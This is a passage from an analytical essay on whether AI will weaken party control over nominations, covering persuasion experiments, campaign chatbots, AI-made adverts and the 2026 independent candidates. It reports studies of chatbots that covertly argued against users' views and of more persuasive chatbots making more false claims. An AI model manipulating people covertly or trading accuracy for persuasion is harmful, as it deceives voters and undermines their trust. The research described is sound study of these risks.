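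An AI company's influence therefore depends heavily on how many voters ask AI about candidates. In France, 11 percent of people used AI to find information about their local campaign in the 2026 municipal elections, according to Terra Nova's *IA et politique* (2026). AI ranked last of 14 sources, behind leaflets and posters and well behind social networks, which reached 32 percent. At that level, an AI company is a minor gatekeeper. Some campaign advisers are preparing for wider use. Le Laboratoire de la République's *Municipales 2026 Investir dans l'IA et dans les citoyens* (2026) advised candidates to make their statements and record easy to find online, since language models learn mainly from the web.

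Users can leave a company that slants its answers, but a weakness that all the models share is harder to avoid. The Argument notes that the main developers train on overlapping text and hire from the same few thousand researchers. If newspapers have written little about a challenger, every chatbot may provide little information about her. This would tend to favour incumbents and well-known candidates, many of whom party leaders also support. The result might look like a return of party control, but party leaders would not have made the choice, and a celebrity with no party backing would benefit just as much.

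Companies would also do only part of a party's work, since they do not ask anyone to run, settle disputes between factions or control the ballot line. They have less reason than a party to care whether a nominee can govern, because only the party loses seats over a bad choice. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that firms controlling the main models are taking on roles that used to belong to public institutions. AI companies already spend money on campaigns, and they have a direct interest in the results because the winners will decide how to regulate them.

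## The case that AI will change little

Some researchers doubt that AI will affect elections much. If they are right, AI will neither further weaken party control over nominations nor shift that control to AI companies. Simon and Altay (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute after predictions that AI would wreck the 2024 elections had failed to come true. They discuss national elections, and not all of their argument applies to primaries.

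### Why political messages rarely move votes

An AI message can affect an election only if a voter notices it and changes their mind. AI makes the message cheaper to produce, but Simon and Altay think the main obstacle is getting anyone to notice it. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 American election cycle, so voters already had far more political messages than they could take in. Most people also get their news from a few sources they trust, and more cheap content from strangers does not change that.

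Voters who do notice a message seldom act on it. In one experiment that Simon and Altay cite, about 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with only a small effect on turnout. In another, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. This had no effect on what people knew, which candidates they liked or whether they voted. Simon and Altay attribute much of this resistance to party loyalty, which many people form early in life and which shapes how they judge new information.

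Using AI to write a different message for every voter may not overcome this resistance. In experiments with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages tailored to the reader persuaded no better than generic ones. Tailoring also needs good data about individuals, which smaller parties often cannot afford, and delivering each message to the right person still costs money. Voters tend to dislike adverts that seem to be based on too much information about them.

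Simon and Altay apply similar reasoning to AI companions, the chatbots that some people treat as friends or partners. They argue that people rarely adopt the politics of a husband or wife, so a chatbot is unlikely to be more persuasive. This is one of their weaker arguments because, as they acknowledge, most couples already agree about politics when they get together, so they have little to persuade each other of.

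The 2024 elections broadly fit their view. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In the United States, *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) concluded that the AI threats people had feared did not change any results. Three presidential candidates who offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., failed to win, as did Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania who used an AI robocaller.

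These cases are better evidence against fears of mass deception than against the idea that AI weakens parties. AI would help outsiders mainly through cheaper staff work and conversations with voters, and counting viral fakes measures neither. The four candidates were also long shots who would probably have lost anyway.

The argument from party loyalty doesn't apply in a primary. The argument about attention is harder to dismiss, since fewer people follow a House primary than a presidential race.

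### What 2026 changed

Some premises of Simon and Altay's July 2025 essay are now out of date. They wrote that AI was persuasive but not necessarily more so than the best existing messages. In experiments published in 2026, AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders. Much of the essay's evidence on targeting came from single messages written by older models, whereas a chatbot can respond to what the voter has just said.

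They also thought that habit and lack of skill would slow campaigns down. In 2024 most Democratic campaigns that used AI kept to simple jobs such as drafting emails and social media posts. By November 2026, Bayar was warning in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (2026) that as more campaigns use chatbots, voters may hear false information or promises that the campaign would not endorse.

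The premise about attention has held up much better. Only about 1 percent of the Wisconsin voters who received AI texts in April 2026 replied. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also describe research by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler on what people ask Grok and ChatGPT, in which 5 to 18 percent of the questions were political, depending on the dataset. People asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than they asked whom to vote for, so few seem to be using a chatbot in place of a party endorsement.

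AI would reach more people if AI companies let campaigns put messages into chatbots' answers. Simon and Altay expected users to resent such a plan and some governments to restrict it, and no company had announced one when they wrote.

### Same media, different rules

Sceptics can also point out that parties have kept more control over nominations in some countries than in others, even where all have television and the internet. If new media decided who controls nominations, parties in all these countries should have lost control to about the same degree. *Democracy within Parties* (2010), by the political scientists Hazan and Rahat, ranks parties by who chooses their candidates, on a scale from 0, where a single leader decides, to 24, where any voter can take part.

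| Who chooses | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A single leader | 0 | Kadima in Israel, 2005–06 |
| A small party elite | 6 | Christian Democrats in Italy, 1957–84 |
| Party delegates | 12 | Main German parties, in most districts since the 1950s |
| Party members | 18 | Labor in Israel, from 1992 |
| All voters | 24 | Primaries in some American states |

In the 2006 Israeli election, parties that chose their candidates in very different ways competed in front of the same television audience. Labor's members chose its candidates, while Likud's central committee chose Likud's. Ariel Sharon, the prime minister, had just left Likud to found Kadima and was choosing the new party's list alone. After he had a stroke, his deputy finished the list, also alone.

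Parties that let members vote on candidates often keep a way to overrule them. Finnish law allows a party to replace up to a quarter of the candidates its members have chosen. Canadian party leaders gained a veto over local choices in 1970, when most homes already had a television. Leaders rarely use the veto, partly because local parties avoid choosing anyone the leader might reject.

A party can also limit who can run for office. In the 1960s the Belgian Socialist Party required would-be candidates to have been members for five years, shop at the Socialist co-operative, subscribe to the party's newspaper and send their children to state schools. No American party could do this, because state laws decide who may enter a primary. When David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, ran for governor of Louisiana as a Republican in 1991, party leaders could repudiate him but could not stop him from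 using the party's name.

Most of Hazan and Rahat's examples date from before social media, but later research suggests that candidate selection remains complicated. *Servants of two (or more) masters*, which covers 184 parties in 35 democracies, finds that existing measures do not capture how complex these parties' selection methods are.

Politicians who cannot get their way inside an established party often start another, and they may control its candidates more tightly than their old party did. Geert Wilders left the VVD, a Dutch centre-right party, and founded the Party for Freedom. According to *Candidacy Eligibility Criteria and Party Unity*, he vetted its candidates himself and stopped admitting new members. Hazan and Rahat report that Berlusconi chose Forza Italia's candidates together with its regional coordinators in the 1990s, and that Winston Peters, who founded New Zealand First,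 had almost complete control over who stood for it.

This comparison is good evidence that new media do not by themselves open a party's nominations, but they may still influence nominations by encouraging parties to change their rules. Hazan and Rahat list technological change among the pressures that lead parties to do so, along with factional rivalry and the wish to improve the party's image after a defeat.

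Control over a party list also matters less if voters leave for a new party. AI could make new parties cheaper to start, and Team Mirai has already won a seat in Japan. An established party might keep full control over its candidates but get fewer of them elected.

### How much control is left to lose

In the United States, sceptics can argue that parties have almost no control left for AI to weaken. Hazan and Rahat wrote that an American party has "little to no influence as a gatekeeper" over who runs. Voters have chosen most nominees for Congress for about a century, and Trump won the 2016 nomination without help from AI or party leaders. If an outsider wins a nomination in 2028 with AI's help, that alone will not show that AI has weakened the parties, because outsiders were already winning.

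The argument that party leaders have little control left to lose is correct about formal control. But if Hassell is right that informal influence still settles most congressional primaries, leaders have a good deal to lose, since AI could replace some of the help that makes candidates depend on them. If Albert and La Raja are right that insiders prevail only when they agree, leaders have less to lose. Political scientists have not resolved this dispute.

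Democrats probably have more to lose than Republicans, because their organisations have protected their preferred candidates better. AI cannot take away either party's influence over election rules.

The sceptics' case is weakest for American congressional primaries. Party leaders there still have some influence to lose, and, unlike in Finland, the law does not protect it.

### What the sceptics concede

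Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates. A House primary with no incumbent is often like that, particularly if the district has lost its local newspaper. They doubt that AI content would work better than anything a person could produce. But a candidate who could not afford a writer or a film crew benefits from AI adverts even if they are no better than professional ones, because she would otherwise have none.

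An effect too small to notice in a presidential election can decide a primary that is crowded, has low turnout, or is as close as Valerie Foushee's was in 2026. This matters most for party gatekeeping in safe seats.

Simon and Altay also concede that the evidence is thin in places and that researchers are losing access to data from platforms and AI companies. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agree that AI did not cause the widespread harm in 2024 that some people feared, but warn that this success "should not be mistaken for stability".

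Parties outside the United States could become more exposed to AI if they hold more open contests. *Intra Party Democracy and Party Unity* (2022) reports that parties in 15 parliamentary democracies balloted their members at least 107 times between 1990 and 2012 when choosing a leader. Some parties have also let registered supporters help choose, as the French Socialists did for their presidential candidates in 2011 and 2017. British Labour did so in its 2015 leadership contest, which elected Jeremy Corbyn, a left-wing backbencher whom few of the party's MPs wanted. These contests were for leader or presidential candidate, not for seats in parliament, but as in an American primary, voters could not use the party label to choose between candidates.

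Such parties can reverse a decision to open up candidate selection more easily than American ones. Likud had opened up its selection by 1996, left it to its central committee from 1999 to 2006, and opened it again in 2008. If AI helped outsiders win a party's open contests, its leaders could try to close them. In most American states, party leaders who wanted to abolish their primary would first have to change the law.

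## Whether AI persuasion can decide a primary

A few hundred votes can decide a low-turnout primary, and in experiments a single conversation with a chatbot has moved opinion by ten points or more. But researchers paid people to have those conversations. To change the result of a primary, a campaign would have to find voters willing to talk to its chatbot without being paid, and the effect would have to last until they voted.

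A persuasion effect is the average change in opinion or vote intention that a message causes, measured in percentage points against a control group. In AI experiments, this effect depends heavily on whether people discuss a policy or a candidate.

### Conversations about issues

The largest experiments were about policy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Adults in Britain rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a chatbot that tried to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points.

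The chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to give facts and evidence worked better than telling them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Giving them details about the listener, such as age, party and existing opinions, helped much less, adding less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results suggest that parties' voter records do little to improve the argument, although they still help a campaign decide whom to contact.

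Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain in persuasion from letting people converse with the AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The Hackenburg result deserves more weight because those experiments were unusually large.

They also showed that a persuasive chatbot need not be expensive. They took a model small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024. An outsider might therefore manage without the best commercial systems. But training the second model took more than 56,000 recorded conversations, so a challenger for a House seat would have to buy such a tool rather than build one.

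More persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. About 30 percent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

### Chatbots against skilled people

To replace a party's volunteers, AI should persuade at least as well as they do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 4,055 people held typed conversations with a chatbot or a human persuader about one of ten British policies, or with a chatbot about a neutral subject as a control. They were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters picked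 the policies, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. These debaters' results did not improve significantly.

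The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It sent 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. A text-message campaign may face a similar limit, because few people want to read 300 words at a time on their phone. Still, even the slowed-down AI matched some of the best debaters in the world and moved opinion by nearly ten points, and few local candidates have volunteers that persuasive.

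All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A neighbour or friend might be more persuasive than either the debaters or the AI, but the experiments did not test this.

The same researchers measured whether people would act on what they heard. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give it. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The donations were real but small, and giving away part of a bonus is easier than changing one's vote.

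*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviour, including signing petitions, but the effects on people's opinions did not predict the effects on what they did. A ten-point change in opinion may therefore produce a change in votes that is larger or smaller than ten points.

Most of the change fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 study, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. A campaign using this kind of persuasion would have to do so in the last few weeks before the primary.

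### Conversations about candidates

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates during the 2024 presidential race. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the gain remained a month later. The initial gain was larger than a typical political advert achieves, but much smaller than chatbots achieved on British policies.

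The chatbots had more effect on voters who opposed the candidate being promoted. The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters by almost four points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by about one and a half. Similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by up to ten points. In Massachusetts, a chatbot that argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than ten points.

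Chatbots seem to do best where opinions are least settled. Nearly every American already had a view of Trump, while few had thought much about legalising psychedelics, a question that carried no party label. But the Canadian and Polish results complicate this explanation, because voters usually know their own country's national candidates. American party loyalty may be unusually strong, or it may be unusually hard to say anything new about Trump. Comparing countries cannot show which of these explains the difference.

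### What a primary might change

Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern with ordinary campaign contact before AI. It changed more votes when voters had no party label to go by, as in ballot measures and primaries, though the evidence for primaries is less certain. If the same holds for AI, a chatbot should persuade primary voters more than it persuaded people about Harris and Trump.

Some of the AI evidence supports this. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). A chatbot may therefore have a strong effect in a House primary, where many voters know almost nothing about the candidates.

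There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people more by discussing a candidate's policies than personality, and rivals in a primary often have nearly the same policies. Chatbots also rely on having many claims to make. In the British experiments, the AI made an average of 37 factual claims per conversation when it wasn't slowed down. A sitting senator's record could supply that many, but a first-time candidate with a short website probably has too few, and making things up may not help. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

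People who vote in primaries follow politics more closely than most. They may already have heard of the candidates, and highly engaged people tend to be harder to persuade.

None of these experiments took place in a primary, and none promoted an unfamiliar candidate. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes instructions that turn a general chatbot into a source of information for voters, but it does not test persuasion. A reasonable guess is that an open conversation about primary candidates would have an effect between 3 points, as with Harris and Trump, and a little over 10, as with the ballot measure. The range is wide because it is extrapolated from other kinds of elections.

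A campaign could test its chatbot's effect on a primary by choosing registered voters at random to receive its texts, then surveying both those voters and the ones it didn't text after the election. The survey would have to include people who ignored the texts, because counting only those who replied would overstate the texts' overall effect, since few people reply. Choosing whole precincts at random would let researchers use official results instead of people's memories, but detecting a small effect would take many precincts.

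### Getting voters into the conversation

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* measures the difference between a persuasive conversation and ordinary chatbot use. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla (who also co-wrote the review of campaign contact) built their own chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and paid them to use it for four weeks to get used to it. The experiment ran for another eight weeks, with at least ten conversations a week.

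One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a vote. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Across all the questions about basic income, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a detectable covert effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

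Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a subject that fits easily into talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, the subject had not come up for two-thirds of the users. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page, 40 percent never encountered it. People rarely turn to chatbots for politics unprompted. Elections or voting came up in about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

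When the chatbot did bring up basic income, its argument was also weak. The sentences that named basic income usually totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users who heard more of these asides were no more persuaded than users who heard fewer. A campaign or company that wants the 21-point effect therefore has to argue properly and at length, which means arguing openly.

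People who had the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they changed their minds anyway. This is encouraging for campaigns, which usually have to be open about which candidate they support. However, the researchers measured the 21-point effect immediately after the conversation. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, about 60 percent of a chatbot's effect remained after three weeks.

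The effect behind the 21-point figure looks smaller on the original five-point scale, where the open conversation moved opinion by about half a point, or 12 percent of the scale's range. It looks larger as a vote, presumably because many people were close to the dividing line and needed only a small push. A small push could also change many votes in a primary where most voters are undecided, but not in one where most already support a candidate.

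Campaigns can text voters first, but only about 1 percent of the Wisconsin voters who got such a text in April 2026 replied. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the chatbot had learned the candidate's voting history and policies, and that it held all its conversations in less than three weeks. Some who replied were probably already interested in the candidate, which would leave fewer minds to change.

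### A worked example

Consider a safe House district with 600,000 adults, where 9 percent vote in the dominant party's primary. That makes 54,000 voters. The number of votes a chatbot wins for a candidate is:

votes gained = primary voters × share who have a conversation × persuasion effect × share of the effect that lasts

The values in the table are illustrative and do not describe any real race. They cover roughly the range that the experiments and early campaigns suggest.

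| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who have a conversation | 1% (540) | 2% (1,080) | 10% (5,400) |
| Persuasion effect | 3 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Share of the effect left on voting day | One third | Half | 60% |
| Votes gained | 5 | 54 | 648 |
| Largest change in the margin | 11 | 108 | 1,296 |

The low case combines the Wisconsin reply rate with the effect on support for Harris and Trump. In the middle case, 2 percent of voters have a proper conversation, the most that Marty Santalucia's figures for his own texting service would allow. The high case assumes that 10 percent of voters reply and that all of them have a full conversation as persuasive as the one about basic income. The margin can change by up to twice the number of votes gained, because a voter who switches from the leading rival takes one vote from that rival and adds one to the candidate.

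In the high case, AI persuasion could narrowly overturn a margin like Valerie Foushee's of about 1,200 votes, but only if nearly all the votes it won came from the leader. In the middle case, it would fall more than a thousand votes short. If the leader were ahead by ten points, the margin would be 5,400 votes. Even at the high case's rate of persuasion, the campaign would need to talk to 22,500 people, or 42 percent of everyone who voted. At the middle case's rate, it would need to talk to all 54,000.

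The main limit is therefore how many voters the chatbot talks to. In the middle case, making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the gain from 54 votes to 108, while having the original chatbot talk to every voter would raise it to 2,700. AI companies are likely to keep improving their models, but a better model does not make strangers more willing to answer a text.

By this arithmetic, ordinary campaign methods compare better with chatbots than the headline experiments imply. If every voter in the example received mail that moved the vote by 1.4 points, as in Kalla and Broockman's most precise primary experiment, and the effect held, the candidate would gain 756 votes, more than in the chatbot's high case. Writing the mail now costs almost nothing, but the campaign still has to pay for printing and postage. A candidate who can afford to reach every voter may therefore gain more votes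 than a rival whose chatbot is more persuasive but talks to only a few people.

The example could underestimate the effect of AI persuasion. Primary voters may be more likely to answer political texts than the undecided voters in Wisconsin, since they care more about politics. The calculation also ignores that a campaign could choose its targets or persuade people to vote who would otherwise have stayed home. But it could overestimate the effect too, because it treats shifts in opinion as votes and assumes that no rival has a chatbot.

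### When rivals have chatbots too

In the experiments, the chatbot argued only one side of a question to each person. In a real primary, a voter may get texts from several candidates. If two rivals reach the same people with equally persuasive chatbots, most of the gains should cancel out. The race would then depend on the candidates' other differences, such as endorsements, fame and the money to reach everyone else. Party leaders can influence some of these.

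Equal access to AI does not guarantee equal results. Lin and colleagues gave a pro-Harris and a pro-Trump chatbot the same kind of task, but the pro-Harris one moved opposing voters more than twice as far. The choice of model also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be the most persuasive. In the British policy experiments, the persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o released within eight months of each other differed by about three points.

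These differences give the companies that build the models some power. If every campaign depends on the same few systems, a company can tilt a contest by deciding what its chatbot will argue for, or by refusing to work for any campaign. Companies have less of this power if a small model that anyone can download is persuasive enough, as one was in the 2025 experiments.

An unfamiliar candidate may also have more to gain from chatbots than an incumbent. If chatbots move settled opinions least, the incumbent's chatbot can do little to change what voters think of her, while the challenger's can do more to shape what they think of him. But her chatbot can also attack the challenger. Voters who have heard nothing about him have no reason to disbelieve an accusation, and in the British experiments people were largely unable to tell a chatbot's false claims from its true ones.

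For their efforts to cancel out, the rivals must also reach the same voters, and at a reply rate of 1 or 2 percent they mostly won't. Each would talk to a few hundred people, many of whom would hear from only one side. Their gains would be small and would partly offset one another in the final count. In a close race, the candidate who can hold more conversations in the last week has the advantage, because the effect has less time to fade and a rival has less time to reply.

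## Whether AI can replace what parties give their candidates

Besides persuading voters, parties make adverts, recruit candidates, lend them the party's name and vouch that they can win. In 2026 several campaigns tried to do without some of this help, and a few used AI to replace it. These campaigns offer only a rough test of the theory that AI lets outsiders run without a party, since nobody can run the same race both with and without AI.

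### Spencer Pratt's free adverts

Spencer Pratt, once the villain of the reality show *The Hills*, ran for mayor of Los Angeles with no political experience. His main opponents were Karen Bass, the Democratic mayor, and Nithya Raman, a progressive city council member. All the candidates ran in a single June primary, and the top two would advance to a November runoff unless someone won more than half the vote. Pratt finished third, with about a quarter of the vote.

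He is a registered Republican, but the election was nonpartisan, so the ballot did not list his party and Republican leaders had no nomination to give. The race can therefore show whether AI can do a party's work for a candidate, but not whether it can help an outsider overcome a party's opposition.

AI did produce the adverts. Pratt's supporters made the AI videos and his campaign only shared them, according to *LA mayor's race* (Haskell, 2026). One cast him as Batman and Bass as the Joker. In another, four women leaving a pilates class confess to each other that they are voting for him. *These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign* (Schneid, 2026) reports more than 5 million views on X for the first and nearly 2 million for the second. A few years ago, a candidate would have needed a film crew to make either.

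AI had little to do with getting people to watch. According to Michigan Public's *Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet'*, Pratt had millions of followers before he ran for office. Elon Musk repeatedly shared his posts with 240 million more, conservative influencers shared them too, and freelancers cut clips of his attacks on city leaders for the campaign.

Factors other than the videos could well explain Pratt's vote. He lost his house in the 2025 Palisades fire and blamed Bass for the city's response. Karen North, a communication professor at the University of Southern California, attributes his rise to how he told that story to angry voters. The *California Post*, a new West Coast edition of the conservative *New York Post*, launched at about the same time as his campaign and, like him, kept portraying the city as in crisis. The podcaster Joe Rogan also endorsed him.

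Party loyalty may explain even more. Registered Democrats outnumber Republicans in Los Angeles by three to one, so if everyone registered with either party had voted along party lines, a Republican would have received about a quarter of their votes, which is roughly the share Pratt got. The match could be a coincidence, since many voters belong to neither party, but it suggests the videos won him few votes beyond those party loyalty would predict. They may have helped Republicans identify their candidate, as a party label normally does.

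The view counts are poor evidence in any case. Five million views is more than the population of the city, so many of them came from people who lived elsewhere or watched more than once. Rick Klein of ABC News wondered whether many of the people sharing the videos voted at all. A series of polls from before and after the videos spread would be better evidence, especially if it separated people who had seen them from people who had not.

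### The Independent Center's search for candidates

The Independent Center wanted to replace a party's recruiters. Its software picked 40 districts, looked for people to run in them, and followed what voters were discussing online. Adam Brandon preferred following these discussions to polling, NPR reported, because a poll records people's opinions at one moment and they may change their minds that evening. In July 2025 Brandon and his colleagues also launched Independent PAC to elect enough independents that neither party would control Congress. He argued in Independent Voter News' *Five Seats, One Revolution* (2025) that five seats would be enough.

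By that winter they planned to run about ten candidates, but the plan later shrank. In July 2026 the Center joined former senator Joe Manchin and his daughter Heather in a new body, the Independent Leadership Council. NPR's *Inside Joe Manchin's new quest to elect more Independents to Congress* describes its launch at a West Virginia resort, where eight candidates met donors. The Council had not yet endorsed any of them. Heather Manchin spoke of backing "a handful" and hoped one or two would win. About two months before the election, the Council had raised $10 million but still had not announced its first slate, according to the Independent Center's *The Independent Movement Is Raising Real Money* (2026).

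Not every independent running in 2026 was the Center's candidate. Semafor's *Manchin launches council to elect independents* names two whom Independent PAC was backing with millions of dollars, Kevin Kiley in California and Bill Hill in Alaska. Murphy (2026), in *Interest group money rolls in to Montana's congressional races*, reports that two large organisations endorsed Senate candidates in Montana in September. One appears to have been the Council, endorsing a third independent, Seth Bodnar.

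The software did not discover Kiley, who was a sitting Republican congressman when he left his party in March 2026. He faced re-election in a district that leaned Democratic, and a Republican strategist called the move his "least-bad option" in Bloomberg Government's *Ditching Republican Label Is a Longshot for California's Kiley* (2026). The Center should have seen the risk, because Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor, had run for mayor of New York outside his party in 2025 and lost. The Independent Center's *3 Trends to Watch Following Tuesday's Elections* concluded that voters had seen through his independent label.

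Hill, a commercial fisherman and retired teacher, looks more like the sort of person the software was supposed to find, but it is unclear whether it played any part in his decision to run. He also had the state Democratic Party's endorsement, so he was not running without party support. On the public record, then, the recruiting tool was never really tested. The Center and the Council mostly offered candidates money, polling and introductions to donors, as a party committee does.

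### The results

No independent won a seat in Congress in November. The table lists the seven candidates whom Independent Voter News, a site that favours independents, had followed. The Alaska vote shares are from the final count in *Republican Nick Begich wins reelection to Alaska's US House seat* (Bohrer, 2026). The rest are early counts from *6 Independents Lost and a 7th Trails in Alaska* (Shinners, 2026).

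| Independent | Seat | Share of vote | Winner | Democrat on the ballot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Hill | Alaska, House | 48.7% (final round) | Nick Begich, Republican, 51.4% | Yes, but the state party backed Hill |
| Dan Osborn | Nebraska, Senate | 43.7% | Pete Ricketts, Republican, 50.4% | No |
| Kevin Kiley | California 6th, House | 42.5% | Richard Pan, Democrat, 57.5% | Yes, the winner |
| Brian Bengs | South Dakota, Senate | 39.5% | Mike Rounds, Republican, 60.5% | No |
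| Seth Bodnar | Montana, Senate | 37.7% | Kurt Alme, Republican, 48.5% | Yes |
| Todd Achilles | Idaho, Senate | 33.7% | Jim Risch, Republican, 56.5% | No |
| Mike Thurow | Wisconsin 6th, House | 1.2% | Glenn Grothman, Republican, 52.8% | Yes |

Alaska took the longest to decide. Voters rank the candidates, and if nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the weakest candidates one at a time and transfer their ballots to each voter's next choice. Begich led on first choices with a little under half the vote, so officials counted the rankings on 18 November. Hill came closer than any of the others, in a state whose rules are unusually favorable to candidates without a party. Alaskans also voted on election day to keep those rules, by 54 to 46 percent (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*).

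In state legislative races, Winger (2026), in *At Least Twelve Independents Elected to State Legislatures*, counts at least twelve independent winners, compared with twelve in 2024. Candidates for these seats have small staffs or none, so cheap software should help them most, and the flat total is mild evidence against the idea that it has made it easier to run as an independent. But Winger counted only winners, and more independents may have run and lost.

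The election also removed the Center's reason for wanting a few seats. A handful of independents has power only when the two parties hold nearly equal numbers of seats, and the Democrats won solid majorities in both chambers.

### Did they lose because they had no party label?

Shinners (2026) argues in *Independents Wrote the 2026 Winning Playbook. Democrats Won on It*, published by Independent Voter News, that independents campaigned early on the cost of living and corruption, that winning Democrats took up the same message, and that voters who wanted to punish the Republicans chose the party that opposed them. Shinners once worked for the Forward Party, which promotes alternatives to the two main parties, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the value of a party label.

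Osborn's two campaigns fit this explanation well. In 2024 he lost a Senate race in Nebraska by 6.7 points. In 2026 he ran for the state's other seat and lost by 6.8, although the country had swung towards the Democrats by about 15 points in between. His second opponent, Ricketts, may have been harder to beat. Still, the national swing seems to have helped Democrats but done very little for Osborn, who had chosen not to run as a Democrat.

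The pollster Matt McDermott goes further in *The Independent Strategy Backfired* (2026), which measures how far each Senate candidate ran ahead of Kamala Harris's 2024 result in the same state. In nine states that Trump had carried by at least 20 points, Democrats improved on Harris by an average of 19.2 points. Osborn, the best of the independents, improved by 14.2. Some of those nine states are in the Deep South, where the Democratic label helps bring out Black voters, so they are a poor guide to Nebraska or Idaho. In Wyoming, a fairer comparison, the Democrat improved by 15.5 points, only about one point more than Osborn.

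Nebraska and Idaho also elected governors that day, and a Democrat ran in each race, so the independents can be compared with Democrats in the same state. Shinners (2026), in *When Democrats Stepped Aside, Independents Outran Them. But Only Slightly*, finds that Osborn lost by 6.8 points while the Democrat running for governor of Nebraska lost by 8.6. In Idaho, Achilles lost by 23 points and the Democrat by 24.7. This comparison holds the voters constant but not the opponents, since a state's governor may be more popular than its senator.

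These comparisons suggest that the missing label hurt independents considerably nationwide but helped or hurt them by a point or two in these states. A Democrat would probably have lost Idaho and Nebraska as well. The larger obstacle was that most voters there are loyal Republicans. The label's value also changes from year to year. In 2024, Osborn did 18 points better than the Democrat who ran for Nebraska's other Senate seat.

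Heather Manchin told NPR in July that independents badly lacked infrastructure, though the 2026 candidates had some. Hill raised $1.17 million between July and September, and Achilles raised more than $1 million by August. Both were outsiders with money who still could not overcome party loyalty. Their losses provide a small part of the evidence needed to test the theory, but no evidence about primaries.

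### Help that still came from a party

The stronger independents also depended on a party's candidates leaving the race. Democratic nominees withdrew in Nebraska, Idaho and South Dakota, and a leading Democrat dropped out in Alaska to support Hill. Some Democrats objected. "What's the independent going to do for the Democratic Party if they win?" asked the strategist Mike Ceraso in Fortune's *Democrats are looking for conservative versions of Bernie Sanders* (2026).

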